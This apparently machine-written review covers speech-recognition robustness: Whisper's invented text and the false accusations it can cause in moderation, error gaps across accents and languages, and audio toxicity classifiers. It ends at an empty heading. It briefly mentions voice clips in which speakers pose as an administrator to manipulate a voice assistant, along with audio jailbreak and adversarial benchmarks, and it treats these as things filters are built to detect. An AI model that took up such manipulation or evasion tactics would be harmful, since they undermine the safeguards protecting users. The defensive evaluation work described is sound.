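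Whisper can compare less favourably with other models on HER than on WER. On SLUE-VoxCeleb, a collection of conversational speech, Whisper large-v2 had a lower WER than a LibriSpeech-trained HuBERT model, 18.2% against 21.3%, but a much higher HER, 11.2% against 2.4%. HuBERT has no decoder like Whisper's, which could explain part of the difference. On the AMI meetings, however, HuBERT had the higher HER, 29.5% against 15.8%.

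Artificial changes also affected the models differently. Shifting the pitch or stretching the recording in time raised the HER of Whisper and a similar translation model by about 242%, and white noise raised it by about 142%. The HER of wav2vec 2.0 rose by 50%.

These figures depend on the judge. In a check on 500 outputs with high error rates, GPT-4o mini's labels matched a human annotator's 60% of the time, while two human annotators agreed 71% of the time. HALAS is a harder test, with human labels on difficult recordings of earnings calls. GPT-4o mini detected 62.6% of the hallucinations in Whisper large-v3's output, but only 30.1% of its detections were correct. At those rates, it would report about twice as many hallucinations as the annotators marked. HER is therefore more reliable for comparing models or datasets than as an absolute count.

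### From an invented threat to a false accusation

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined Whisper's hallucinations, which are passages of text it invents. They used interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. In April and May 2023 they ran 13,140 short segments through OpenAI's transcription service and looked for extra words that differed between the two runs. A manual check confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The method would miss text that Whisper invented identically in both runs.

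Across the two runs, 312 transcripts contained hallucinations. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these harmful in at least one of three ways:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes.
- 13% invented names, relationships or illnesses.
- 8% imitated an authority, for example by directing the reader to a website.

Hallucinations were disproportionately common in recordings with a larger share of silence, which is common in aphasia. Invented text therefore affected speakers who already had difficulty expressing themselves more often.

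One speaker was retelling a story in which a boy takes an umbrella. Whisper transcribed that sentence correctly, then added several more, about a "terror knife" and the killing of "a number of people". In a cascade, a text classifier would correctly flag the killing in this transcript, and a moderator who read it without playing the audio would have no reason to disagree. The speaker would then be accused of violent talk because of sentences Whisper invented.

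*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper produced an obscene threat from a clip without speech. If the same thing happened when a player's open microphone picked up a fan, the chat log would contain a threat to the other players under that player's name, even if the player had said nothing.

About 59 of the 26,280 transcripts in *Careless Whisper*, or 0.22%, contained invented violence, innuendo or stereotypes. At that rate, roughly 22 of 9,900 harmless voice-chat clips would acquire such text. A filter that correctly flagged 90 harmful clips in the same batch could also wrongly flag up to about 22 harmless ones because of invented text alone. The rate in voice chat may well be different, and not every invented passage would break a platform's rules. Recognisers with the same WER could produce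 very different numbers of these false flags.

Invented text can also hide abuse. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Whisper large-v3 transcribed the nonsense phrase "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you." If the model replaced a threat in the same way, a cascade would pass the clip as harmless.

An audio classifier avoids both problems unless its training labels come from machine transcripts, as they did for Roblox's classifier. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) similarly notes that Distil-Whisper and other recognisers trained on Whisper's output can inherit its defects.

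### Later measurements

Hallucination rates vary widely between recordings. Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of the hallucinations, which suggests that the model learned a lot from video captions. The kind of sound mattered less than its length. In a smaller experiment, Whisper invented text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips. A brief click or a long pause on an open microphone is therefore riskier than a noise that lasts about ten seconds.

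Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that the same model produced text for 86.88% of clips in another set without speech, compared with 72.63% for the much smaller Whisper small. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* found that larger Whisper models generally had lower HERs on actual speech, with diminishing gains. A developer who switches to a larger model could therefore see fewer hallucinations when people are talking but more when nobody is.

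HALAS is the most careful count of hallucinations in real speech. Its annotators checked the output of seven recognisers on 3,611 clips from earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries. Hallucination rates ranged from 21.4% to 43.8%. The researchers selected clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so these rates don't represent everyday use. But the clips are unaltered speech, and some of the transcripts with hallucinations had a WER as low as 6.25%. GPT-4o mini, again acting as judge, rated more than a quarter of each model's hallucinations as severe distortions of meaning.

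In the earlier comparison, Whisper large-v3 had a higher WER under shift than the other Whisper models' results predicted from its LibriSpeech score. But it hallucinated on only 23.8% of the HALAS clips, compared with 43.8% for large-v2, and *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* reports that its HER was no higher than large-v2's on all twelve datasets without crafted inputs. An upgrade that looks useless or harmful when measured by effective robustness may still reduce the number of invented accusations.

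Newer recognisers have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of files containing only noise, and a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio for 35.5%. The paper's own system scored 4.5% on a test set its developers assembled. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two speech models built on language models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. They rarely hallucinated on VoxPopuli's parliamentary speeches, but did so on up to 20% of the noisier CallHome telephone data, which is a natural shift.

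A low rate per clip can still mean frequent hallucinations in long recordings. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained invented text. The rate in *Careless Whisper*, about 1.2% per transcript of a ten-second segment, is consistent with this. If the segments are independent, that rate implies about a 30% chance of at least one hallucination in five minutes of speech. A platform that judges users by whole sessions would encounter hallucinations far more often than the rate per clip suggests.

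Removing non-speech audio before transcription prevents many hallucinations. Barański and colleagues took speech padded with other sounds and used a voice-activity detector, a small program that finds the parts containing speech, to discard the rest. The share of transcripts with detected hallucinations fell from 21.3% to 0.2%, and WER fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that altering the recogniser itself reduced hallucinations on audio without speech by over 80%, with no loss of accuracy on speech.

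Neither result shows that the remedy works on clips that contain speech, such as those in HALAS, which a voice-activity detector would keep. The best detector in HALAS used Whisper large-v3's internal activity and caught 58.5% of the transcripts with hallucinations, but only 53.9% of its alarms were correct. A cascade that relied on it would let through about four in ten transcripts containing invented text and wrongly flag many that contained none.

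## Error rates by accent, dialect and language

A recogniser can have a low average word error rate (WER) and still transcribe some groups of speakers poorly, because the average gives most weight to the speakers who appear most often in the test. To find these groups, researchers sort recordings by the speaker's accent, ethnicity, age or first language and calculate a separate WER for each group.

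### Second-language speakers of English

*Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Roll and Graham, 2025) tested ten recognisers on more than 300 varieties of English. The recognisers were six Whisper models, three Nvidia Canary models and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. All ten made more errors with second-language speakers of English than with native speakers.

The relative disadvantage of second-language speakers tended to grow as models became larger and more accurate for first-language speakers. Roll and Graham define it as

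relative gap = (second-language WER − first-language WER) / first-language WER

It rose from 244% for Whisper tiny to 504% for Whisper medium. But these averages reflect more than accent, because the two groups' recordings come mostly from different collections. The first-language speakers in the Whisper comparison were reading aloud, while many of the second-language speakers were learners taking a test or using a practice website.

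The Speech Accent Archive allows a fairer comparison because everyone in it reads the same paragraph. The two WER columns below come from Roll and Graham, and the gaps are calculated from those columns.

| Whisper model | First-language WER | Second-language WER | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 | 231% |
| base | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 | 276% |
| small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 | 331% |
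| medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 | 360% |
| large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 | 367% |

From the tiny model to the large one, the WER falls by nearly two-thirds for second-language speakers and by three-quarters for first-language speakers, so the absolute gap shrinks while the relative gap grows. The last change in the relative gap, at the large model, means little because rounding alone could put that model's relative gap anywhere between 337% and 400%.

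A baseline trend like those used to measure effective robustness explains this pattern. When second-language accuracy is plotted against first-language accuracy on the logit scale, the six Whisper models (these five and a tuned version of the large one) lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.82. When errors are rare, a slope below 1 means that halving the first-language WER cuts the second-language WER by less than half, here by about 43%. The ratio of second-language to first-language WER therefore rises as models improve along the line. By this measure, the larger Whisper models are as robust to second-language accents as their first-language scores predict.

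The size of the gap also depends on the speakers and the recordings. The largest Canary model had a WER of about 10% for speakers of tonal languages such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, but about 5.5% for speakers of languages with stress accents. Most models did almost equally well on first-language and second-language speakers in a sample of Common Voice.

The relative gap between groups does not always grow with model size. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine recognisers on about 43,000 recordings and divided the WER of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group. Across six accents in Common Voice, this ratio rose from 3.2 for Whisper small to 5.3 for Whisper large-v3. But it fell from 2.7 to 1.8 between the smaller and larger versions of Qwen3-ASR, mainly because the WER for the worst-served accent dropped from 11.1%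 to 8.0%.

Ginjala and colleagues suggest that error rates differ more between accents when a model compresses the audio heavily before passing it to its language model. Among three models with about two billion parameters, the ratio of error rates between accents rose with compression. The evidence is thin because the three models also differ in training data, and because the most compressed model had a smaller ratio between ethnic groups than the least compressed one.

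### Which gap matters to a filter

A developer choosing a recogniser for a filter should look at each group's error rate before the ratio between groups. Ginjala and colleagues also tested models on Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings of people in the United States reading the same prompted sentences. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for White speakers, while the larger Qwen3-ASR model had 8.5% and 2.8%. Whisper's error rates are closer together, but choosing it for that reason would make recognition worse for both groups.

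The relative gap shows how the remaining errors are distributed. Suppose two groups each contribute 10,000 harmless clips. An old filter wrongly flags 400 clips from the first group and 100 from the second, while a new filter wrongly flags 120 and 20. The first group has 280 fewer clips wrongly flagged, but its share of all wrongly flagged clips rises from 80% to 86%. This share matters if the flagged clips become training data for the next filter, which could then associate the first group's speech with abuse even more strongly.

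Comparing only the best-served and worst-served groups can also exaggerate inequality when the groups are small. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) simulated groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 20 groups of 50 cases each, the highest and lowest measured rates differed by an average of 15.5 percentage points through chance alone. Chance may also have inflated one of the largest gaps that Ginjala and colleagues report. Whisper small had a WER of 1.0% for native speakers of Filipino and 14.3% for native speakers of French. These were the lowest and highest rates among 21 language groups, and the minimum group size was 50 recordings.

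### African American speakers, age and background noise

Of the seven ethnic groups in Fair-Speech, Black speakers had the highest WER with all nine recognisers. Everyone read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain this, but differences in recording quality might. Roll and Graham warn that such differences can distort comparisons between groups.

Prompted sentences also leave out the grammar of African American English, so they test only part of the difficulty. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) reviews earlier work on both grammar and pronunciation. One study found more errors around habitual "be", which marks a repeated action, as in "they be working late". Another found that the pronunciation feature most often behind errors was dropping a consonant at the end of a word, so that "cold" sounds like "coal". Spontaneous interviews contain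 both features. The comparison of released models showed that Whisper large-v3 makes more errors than large-v2 on the CORAAL interviews.

The age group with the highest WER depends on the model. In Fair-Speech, speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest WER of any age group with Whisper large-v3 (11.4%) but the lowest with the larger Qwen3-ASR model (2.8%).

Fair-Speech has no speakers under 18, and the youngest age group in the Common Voice results is teenagers, so good scores on these collections are no evidence that a filter for a children's game would recognize its users' speech. Neither audit grouped speakers by speech impairment. This matters because in the aphasia interviews in *Careless Whisper*, the long pauses typical of the disorder were associated with invented text.

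Noise can widen an accent gap that looks small in clean audio. The larger Qwen3-ASR model had the smallest accent ratio of the nine recognisers, but when Ginjala and colleagues added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, its WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents. Accented speech with background noise is common in voice chat, but an evaluation that tests accents only in quiet recordings and noise only with standard accents would not cover it.

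Very severe damage to the audio can instead reduce the ratio of error rates between groups. When the researchers silenced 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, the ratio between ethnic groups fell for every model because all groups had high error rates. A small ratio can therefore mean that a recogniser performs badly for every group.

### A group that the average hides

A single figure for effective robustness, like an average WER, can hide a model's results for a particular group. The table below uses Ginjala and colleagues' Common Voice results for Whisper small and large-v3. The predicted WER for large-v3 on each accent combines the small model's WER on that accent, the two models' LibriSpeech WERs (3.5% for small and 1.9% for large-v3) and the slope of the trend through the earlier Whisper models (0.851). The last column is effective robustness, ρ, in percentage points.

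| Accent | Whisper small | Large-v3, predicted | Large-v3, measured | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 16.6% | 10.5% | 11.0% | −0.4 |
| African | 20.3% | 13.1% | 13.0% | +0.1 |
| Australian | 8.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% | −0.3 |
| Canadian | 6.3% | 3.8% | 3.6% | +0.2 |
| English (England) | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.7% | +0.5 |
| Indian | 17.6% | 11.2% | 19.0% | −7.8 |
| US | 11.5% | 7.1% | 7.5% | −0.4 |

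Large-v3 is within half a point of the trend overall and for five of the six accents, but it falls 7.8 points below the trend for Indian accents. Speakers with Indian accents supplied only 511 of about 16,400 recordings, so their shortfall moves the overall figure by roughly a quarter of a point. The predictions assume the same slope for every accent, but large-v3 would fall short of the prediction for Indian accents under any rising trend, because it did worse on them than the small model.

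The cause is specific to Whisper large-v3. Whisper medium, which is between Whisper small and large-v3 in size, has a WER of 13.2% on the same accent. Half of large-v3's errors on this accent are inserted words, many of them in repeated phrases. Large-v3 replaces fewer words with wrong ones than Whisper small does (8.3% against 12.9%).

*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) reports disparities among second-language speakers that stay hidden when researchers treat all accents alike, and it proposes adding fairness between accents to the training objective.

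### Differences between languages

Differences between languages are much larger than those between English accents. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper's WER in each language on FLEURS with the hours of transcribed training audio in that language. On logarithmic scales, a straight line accounted for 83% of the variation (an r² of 0.83), and the error halved with each 16-fold increase in data. This corresponds to

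WER ≈ c · H^(−1/4)

where H is the number of hours and c is a constant. A language with 100 hours of audio should therefore have about three times the error of one with 10,000 hours. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than the line predicts. Radford and colleagues suggest that Whisper transfers less from its mostly Indo-European training data to distant languages, that its way of splitting text suits some scripts poorly, or that the audio quality varies.

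In later experiments by Chen and colleagues, training hours explained only about half of the variation in error rates between languages, less than they did for Whisper. Spanish and Italian often reached lower error rates with less data than English and French, whose spelling follows pronunciation less closely. These results are not directly comparable with Whisper's, because Chen and colleagues trained on part of FLEURS and Whisper was not trained on it.

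Chen and colleagues also found that larger models helped languages with little data. In the 50 languages with the fewest hours of data, the average WER fell from 59% to 45% as the models grew from one to nine billion parameters. They conclude that larger models can reduce bias. However, this 14-point drop removes only 24% of the errors, while the overall scaling trend for English in the same experiments implies that a ninefold increase in model size would remove about a third. If English followed that trend between these two sizes, the relative gap between English and these languages widened, as it did for second-language speakers. At a WER of 45%, a cascade would also have little reliable text to classify.

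Newer systems cover many more languages, but error rates are still much higher for languages with little training data. *Omnilingual ASR* reports character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of wrong words. On the 81 FLEURS languages that Whisper supports, its largest model averaged 5.6%, against 22.6% for Whisper large-v3. Across the languages it was trained on, the average was 3.1% for those with more than 50 hours of transcribed audio and 18.0% for those with fewer than ten. If wrong letters were spread at random, a character error rate of 18% would affect about 63% of five-letter words. Real errors cluster, so the share is probably lower, but a filter that looks for particular words would still miss many of them.

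The developers also tested 32 languages left out of training. The best model without examples had a character error rate of 26.3%, compared with 14.4% for a version given ten transcribed recordings in the language before each test clip. A few recordings can therefore considerably reduce errors in a language absent from the training data.

### Who is speaking and who is mentioned

A filter can be biased against a group in two ways. It may treat the same sentence differently depending on who says it, such as by flagging a harmless joke only when the speaker has an Indian accent. Or it may flag a harmless sentence because it mentions a group, such as women or Muslims, regardless of who says it. Error rates by accent are relevant to the first kind of bias, but the most direct comparison of speech filters concerns the second.

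Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, relabelled 1,954 English and Spanish clips from the MuTox test set. Annotators marked whether each clip was toxic and which groups it mentioned, and they corrected the machine transcripts, 21% of which contained errors. The researchers then compared four classifiers:

- ETOX looks for words from a list in the transcript.
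- Detoxify is a neural network that classifies the transcript.
- MuTox is a neural network trained on speech and text that receives both the audio and the transcript.
- MuTox-ASR has the same training but receives only the transcript.

ETOX and MuTox-ASR had higher false-positive rates when a clip mentioned a group, while MuTox's rate was already low and fell further. Bell and colleagues conclude that access to the audio reduces bias against the groups mentioned, perhaps because tone helps distinguish an insult from a neutral remark.

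The comparison between MuTox and MuTox-ASR supports this conclusion, but Detoxify's results complicate it. Detoxify never receives the audio, yet its false-positive rate was also low and also fell when clips mentioned a group. A well-trained text classifier may therefore avoid much of the bias without the audio. MuTox raised few false alarms but had the lowest F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Bell and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and ran no significance tests.

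Correcting the transcripts slightly improved the text-based classifiers but had little or no effect on their false positives for clips that mentioned groups. Robust transcription therefore does not guarantee dependable filtering, because even a perfect recogniser would give a biased classifier the words that trigger its false positives. Bell and colleagues note that better transcription may help more in languages with higher error rates than English and Spanish.

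Their study provides little evidence about bias against speakers, because annotators were told not to infer who was speaking. They typically marked a clip's toxicity as impossible to decide if it contained a slur that some communities use among themselves. Evidence about text classifiers suggests that this kind of bias can enter a cascade even when the transcript is correct. According to *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than harmless posts in Standard American English at almost every threshold. A recogniser that transcribes the dialect accurately would pass on the features that trigger these false flags.

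Text classifiers also have gaps between languages, and these can widen with model size even in absolute terms. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs or profanity and on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as criticism of a hateful remark. They measured how often a system scored a random hateful statement above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The average score across nine languages rose from 0.65 with the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the 8-billion-parameter version. The score for Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and the score for Hindi written in Latin letters stayed at 0.54.

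The larger Qwen3Guard model missed 77% of the hateful statements in romanised Hindi but flagged fewer harmless sentences there than in any other language. An audit that reported only false positives would rank these users as the best treated, although the filter gives them little protection. The same problem could arise in a cascade, since *Omnilingual ASR* reports that some of its models often transcribe speech in the wrong script. Sabadin and colleagues used short, artificial sentences to test guard models built to check requests to chatbots. All three authors have ties to a company that sells harm-detection software, though they did not test its products.

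An audio classifier doesn't use a transcript, but it may still pick up the speaker's accent. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that every recogniser it examined clearly separated second-language speech from first-language speech in its internal representations. A filter built on such an encoder could therefore come to rely on accent as a spurious feature, as it could on headset noise.

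None of these studies measured a speech filter's errors by the speaker's accent or dialect. Fair-Speech suggests how researchers could. They would have people from each group read the same harmful and harmless sentences, then compare the filter's recall and false-positive rate between groups. Because the words would be identical, any consistent difference would have to come from the voices or the recordings.

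## Tests of classifiers that detect harmful speech

### Two recognisers with the same error rate

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 clips of voice chat, each ten words long. Fifty of the clips are harmful, each because of a single word that makes it a threat or a slur. Two recognisers transcribe the clips, and both make 500 errors in the 10,000 words, a word error rate (WER) of 5%. The first makes errors only on words such as "the", "of" and "a". The second makes 450 errors of that kind and gets all 50 harmful words wrong. A flawless text classifier would catch every harmful clip in the first recogniser's transcripts and none in the second's.

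If the two recognisers also had equal WERs on the reference test set, they would have the same effective robustness. Real recognisers presumably fall between these extremes. One trained on captions with the swear words masked, for example, might be closer to the second.

A low enough WER would still guarantee something. Suppose that each harmful clip contains one decisive word and that these words make up a share h of all the words spoken. In the worst case every error removes a decisive word, so that

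lowest possible recall = 1 − WER / h

or zero if the result is negative. In the example h is 0.5%. A WER of 0.5% is then compatible with missing every harmful clip, and a guaranteed recall of 90% would need a WER of 0.05%, or one error in 2,000 words. The best recent recognisers make more than twenty times as many errors on clean audiobooks. WER alone therefore puts no useful limit on missed threats, and only tests on harmful speech can show how often recognition errors matter.

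### Reusing a recogniser's representations

An audio classifier needs no transcript, but it may depend on vectors from a model trained to recognise speech. Chemudupati, Tahaei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations*, tested whether such vectors remain useful for other tasks when the recordings are noisy. They froze the weights of Whisper's 74-million-parameter English model, trained a small classifier on its vectors for each task, and added background noise and room echo to the test recordings. They did the same with WavLM Base+, an encoder trained on 94,000 hours of speech without transcripts.

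| Task | Whisper, clean | Whisper, noise and echo | WavLM, clean | WavLM, noise and echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting command words | 97.6% | 88.2% | 97.4% | 72.4% |
| Classifying the intent of a command | 95.2% | 80.9% | 99.0% | 68.2% |
| Recognising one of four emotions | 65.0% | 38.2% | 68.7% | 27.1% |

On command words, the two models are almost equally accurate on clean speech, but Whisper is 16 points more accurate in noise and echo. On intents and emotions, Whisper is less accurate than the other model on clean speech but more accurate in noise and echo. So some of Whisper's robustness carries over to tasks other than transcription, which supports the third premise of the argument for robust filters.

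The support is weaker for tasks that depend on the voice more than the words. Whisper recognized emotions in noise with 38.2% accuracy, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so it lost most of the ability it had in quiet. Vectors from the frozen model identified the right speaker among 1,251 people only 7.6% of the time, compared with 89.4% for WavLM. Retraining all of Whisper's weights raised its accuracy to 84.9%, but Chemudupati and colleagues tested only frozen models in noise, and they left speaker identification out of those tests. They also took the vectors from Whisper's decoder, whereas speech filters usually use the encoder.

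A more recent system, *VoiceSHIELD-Small* from the company Emvo, applies a frozen Whisper encoder directly to harmful speech. Emvo added a classifier with 130,000 parameters and trained it on 5,363 studio recordings by voice actors. In the harmful clips, speakers try to manipulate a voice assistant, for example by posing as an administrator and asking for a password reset. On 947 test clips, the system was 99.16% accurate, missing seven of 300 harmful clips and flagging one of 647 harmless ones.

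Most of the eight errors occurred under conditions that a robust encoder should handle. Four of the seven clips the system missed had substantial background noise, and the harmless clip it flagged had a non-native accent and two people talking at once. Eight errors are too few to estimate a failure rate. The developers have not measured how the system performs over telephone lines, with poor microphones or in echoing rooms, so the encoder's reputation for robustness is the only reason to expect the system to work there.

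### The same classifier with and without a transcript

*MuTox*, a paper from Meta, gives the clearest comparison of a cascade with an audio classifier, since it builds both from the same parts. Both use SONAR, a set of encoders that turn speech or text into vectors in a shared space, so a spoken sentence and its written form get similar vectors. A small classifier then labels the vector. The audio version computes the vector from the recording, while the cascade computes it from a Whisper large-v2 transcript.

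The dataset has 20,000 clips each for English and Spanish and 4,000 for each of 28 other languages, mostly between two and eight seconds long. Annotators labelled profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, and violent or bullying language as toxic, but not statements such as "I hate this movie". They could also mark an aggressive tone or a veiled threat as the reason for a toxic label. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic clip above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. To measure recall, the developers set both versions to the same precision (the share of flagged clips that are toxic), about 40% for English and Spanish and 30% for the other languages shown.

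| Language | AUC, audio | AUC, cascade | Recall, audio | Recall, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.75 | 23% | 67% |
| Spanish | 0.65 | 0.73 | 32% | 74% |
| Dutch | 0.87 | 0.76 | 84% | 52% |
| Vietnamese | 0.84 | 0.80 | 80% | 68% |
| Bengali | 0.88 | 0.89 | 45% | 50% |
| Average of 30 languages | 0.79 | 0.80 | 48% | 58% |

In English, the cascade caught almost three times as many toxic clips as the audio version, although the developers describe the two designs as performing on par because their averages are similar. The cascade had the higher AUC in 19 languages and the audio version in nine, and they tied in two. Most of the differences are only a few hundredths, and some languages have very few toxic test clips (38 for Bengali). The developers suggest that transcription quality varies between languages.

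However, transcription quality alone does not explain the ranking, and nobody could have predicted it from WER. On one Bengali test, the largest Whisper model made more errors than there were words, yet the cascade's AUC is higher for Bengali than for English, one of Whisper's best languages. This does not mean that bad transcripts help, because the recordings and the difficulty of the toxic clips also differ between languages.

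The selection of clips also favours the cascade. To find enough toxic speech, the developers first ran text classifiers over transcripts and sent the suspicious clips to annotators. A threat conveyed only by the voice, or one whose key word was missing from the transcript, was less likely to enter the toxic set. According to *MuTox*, earlier English experiments found that audio classifiers outperformed text classifiers most clearly on speech from outside the training domain. If that holds generally, a comparison on clips from the training domain would underestimate the value of audio classifiers under distribution shift.

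### Swearing and bullying

The type of abuse can affect a score as much as the design of the filter. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a single audio classifier found profanity far more reliably than bullying. It began from Whisper's small encoder, and the researchers tried to improve its grasp of meaning by adding a second objective during training:

L = α · L_classifier + (1 − α) · L_text

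L_classifier penalises wrong labels. L_text compares the clip's vector, x, with the vector of its transcript, y, which comes from a separate text encoder. In the version that worked best,

L_text = −log( exp(sim(x, y)) / Σ exp(sim(x, yⱼ)) )

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and the sum runs over the clip's own transcript and a set of others. To make this loss small, the speech encoder has to place each clip nearer to its own transcript than to the rest. The best setting for α was 0.1, the lowest of the three that the researchers tried. The text encoder plays no part once training is over.

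The scores below are average precision, which averages the precision over all levels of recall.

| Category | Share of English test audio | Without text objective | With text objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 64% | 93.8% | 95.4% |
| Racism | 11% | 66.3% | 77.3% |
| Bullying | 15% | 37.2% | 40.8% |
| Dating and sexting | 12% | 35.4% | 37.9% |

A classifier that guessed at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the category's share of the test set, so the score for profanity is higher partly because profanity makes up more of the test set. But racism and bullying have similar shares, and the classifier's score for racism is nearly twice its score for bullying. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to keywords, which indicate profanity and racism more often than bullying. All four scores come from the same encoder and test collection. An encoder that recognised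 every word correctly could still fail to distinguish bullying from banter between friends.

The researchers also trained a classifier on five languages, adding between 615 hours (German) and 3,840 hours (Portuguese) of voice chat to the English data. The text objective helped in almost every language and category, with the largest relative gain, 23%, for bullying in German. It seemed to help more where there was less training audio.

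These results fit the researchers' conclusion that detecting toxic speech is mainly a matter of representing its meaning, but they also partly reflect how the training data was labeled. The labels came from transcripts, so a clip with harmless words and a menacing voice would usually have been labeled "no violation", and training would have done little to teach the model about tone.

### Harm in the voice or the background

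Ba and colleagues trained a classifier, ToxiAlert, on labels that distinguish toxic words from toxic delivery. Their dataset has 6,728 clips that are toxic only in their delivery, 6,953 only in their words and 2,551 in both. Audio models proposed labels for the real recordings, and two experts then labelled every clip independently, with good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). ToxiAlert separated toxic from safe clips with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 64.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio, two general models that had not trained on the dataset.

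ToxiAlert did best on clips where only the delivery was toxic, which a transcript would miss. Of these, it put 91.6% of the sarcastic clips, 97.6% of the horror clips and 98.1% of the sexual clips in the right category. But it correctly classified only 39.3% of clips in the discrimination category, where harm tends to lie in the words. The high scores need checking on real speech, because a classifier could learn to recognise the dataset's synthetic voices and treat them as a sign of toxicity.

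ToxiAlert's encoder is a LibriSpeech-trained wav2vec 2.0 Large, the kind of recogniser that made far more errors than Whisper on speech other than audiobooks. The strongest filter on a particular test can therefore be built on a recogniser with poor effective robustness. Nobody knows whether a Whisper encoder would have done better on this test, or whether ToxiAlert would keep its lead in a noisy room.

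AudioGuard, a system by Kang and colleagues, checks for harmful sounds and harmful words in parallel. Its sound component uses a speaker-recognition encoder and can identify more than 6,000 public figures, as well as children's voices and noises such as gunfire. Its content component transcribes speech with Whisper large-v3 and uses a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 to assign one of 15 kinds of harm or the label "safe". The researchers tested AudioGuard on three parts of their own AudioSafetyBench and on four outside benchmarks. They counted a prediction as correct only if both the sound label and the content label were right.

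| Test set | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| AudioSafetyBench, non-speech sounds | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs generated voices | 89.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% |
| Nemotron-Audio (unsafe content) | 91.3% | 90.0% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench (attempts to get round a model's rules) | 89.3% | 86.2% | 82.9% |
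| Omni-SafetyBench (several kinds of attack) | 74.3% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| AdvWave (audio altered to deceive models) | 95.3% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| Average | 87.1% | 74.0% | 67.2% |

AudioGuard's accuracy varies by 21 points between test sets. GPT-Audio's varies by 63 points and is lowest on the speech clips of AudioSafetyBench and highest on AdvWave. The two general models also swap ranks on AdvWave. A single accuracy figure for any of these systems would depend mostly on the choice of benchmark.

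The largest gap in the table comes mainly from recognizing voices. On the speech clips, Gemini 3 judged the content correctly 93.4% of the time, almost as often as AudioGuard's content component (93.6%). It fell behind because the test also required it to identify a child or name a public figure from the voice, which it did correctly for 35.7% of clips. That gap would matter to a platform worried about impersonation, but the 93% figures would be more informative for one concerned with ordinary bullying in voice chat.

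The benchmark also puts cascades at a disadvantage because its harmful speech consists of clips that an ordinary transcript filter had failed to flag. *MuTox*, by contrast, used text classifiers to find harmful clips. This difference in selection could by itself make audio information look essential in the benchmark and dispensable in *MuTox*.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The combined score counts a clip as correct only if both labels are right, so it can't exceed either component score on the same clips. But AudioGuard's combined score is higher than its content score on Nemotron-Audio (91.3% against 86.2%) and higher than its sound score on the ElevenLabs clips (89.0% against 79.0%). Kang and colleagues may have calculated the component scores differently, but neither pair is possible under the metric as described. The ranking on those two sets is therefore less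 certain than it appears.

The researchers' smaller experiments help explain what makes such a filter robust. Mixing background noise into the speech clips lowered AudioGuard's accuracy from 83.2% to 79.3% but barely changed Gemini 3's, which was much lower to begin with. Replacing AudioGuard's speaker encoder with WavLM-Large, which they describe as stronger, raised accuracy on clean speech clips to 85.3% but lowered it from 89.0% to 84.5% on the ElevenLabs clips.

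The damage that recognition errors do to a cascade can also depend on how its text classifier was trained. The researchers turned training sentences into synthetic speech and back into text with a recogniser, so that the classifier learned from typical transcription mistakes. This raised content accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6% on the speech clips and from 93.2% to 95.9% on the ElevenLabs clips, removing more than a third of the errors in each case.

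### When the policy changes

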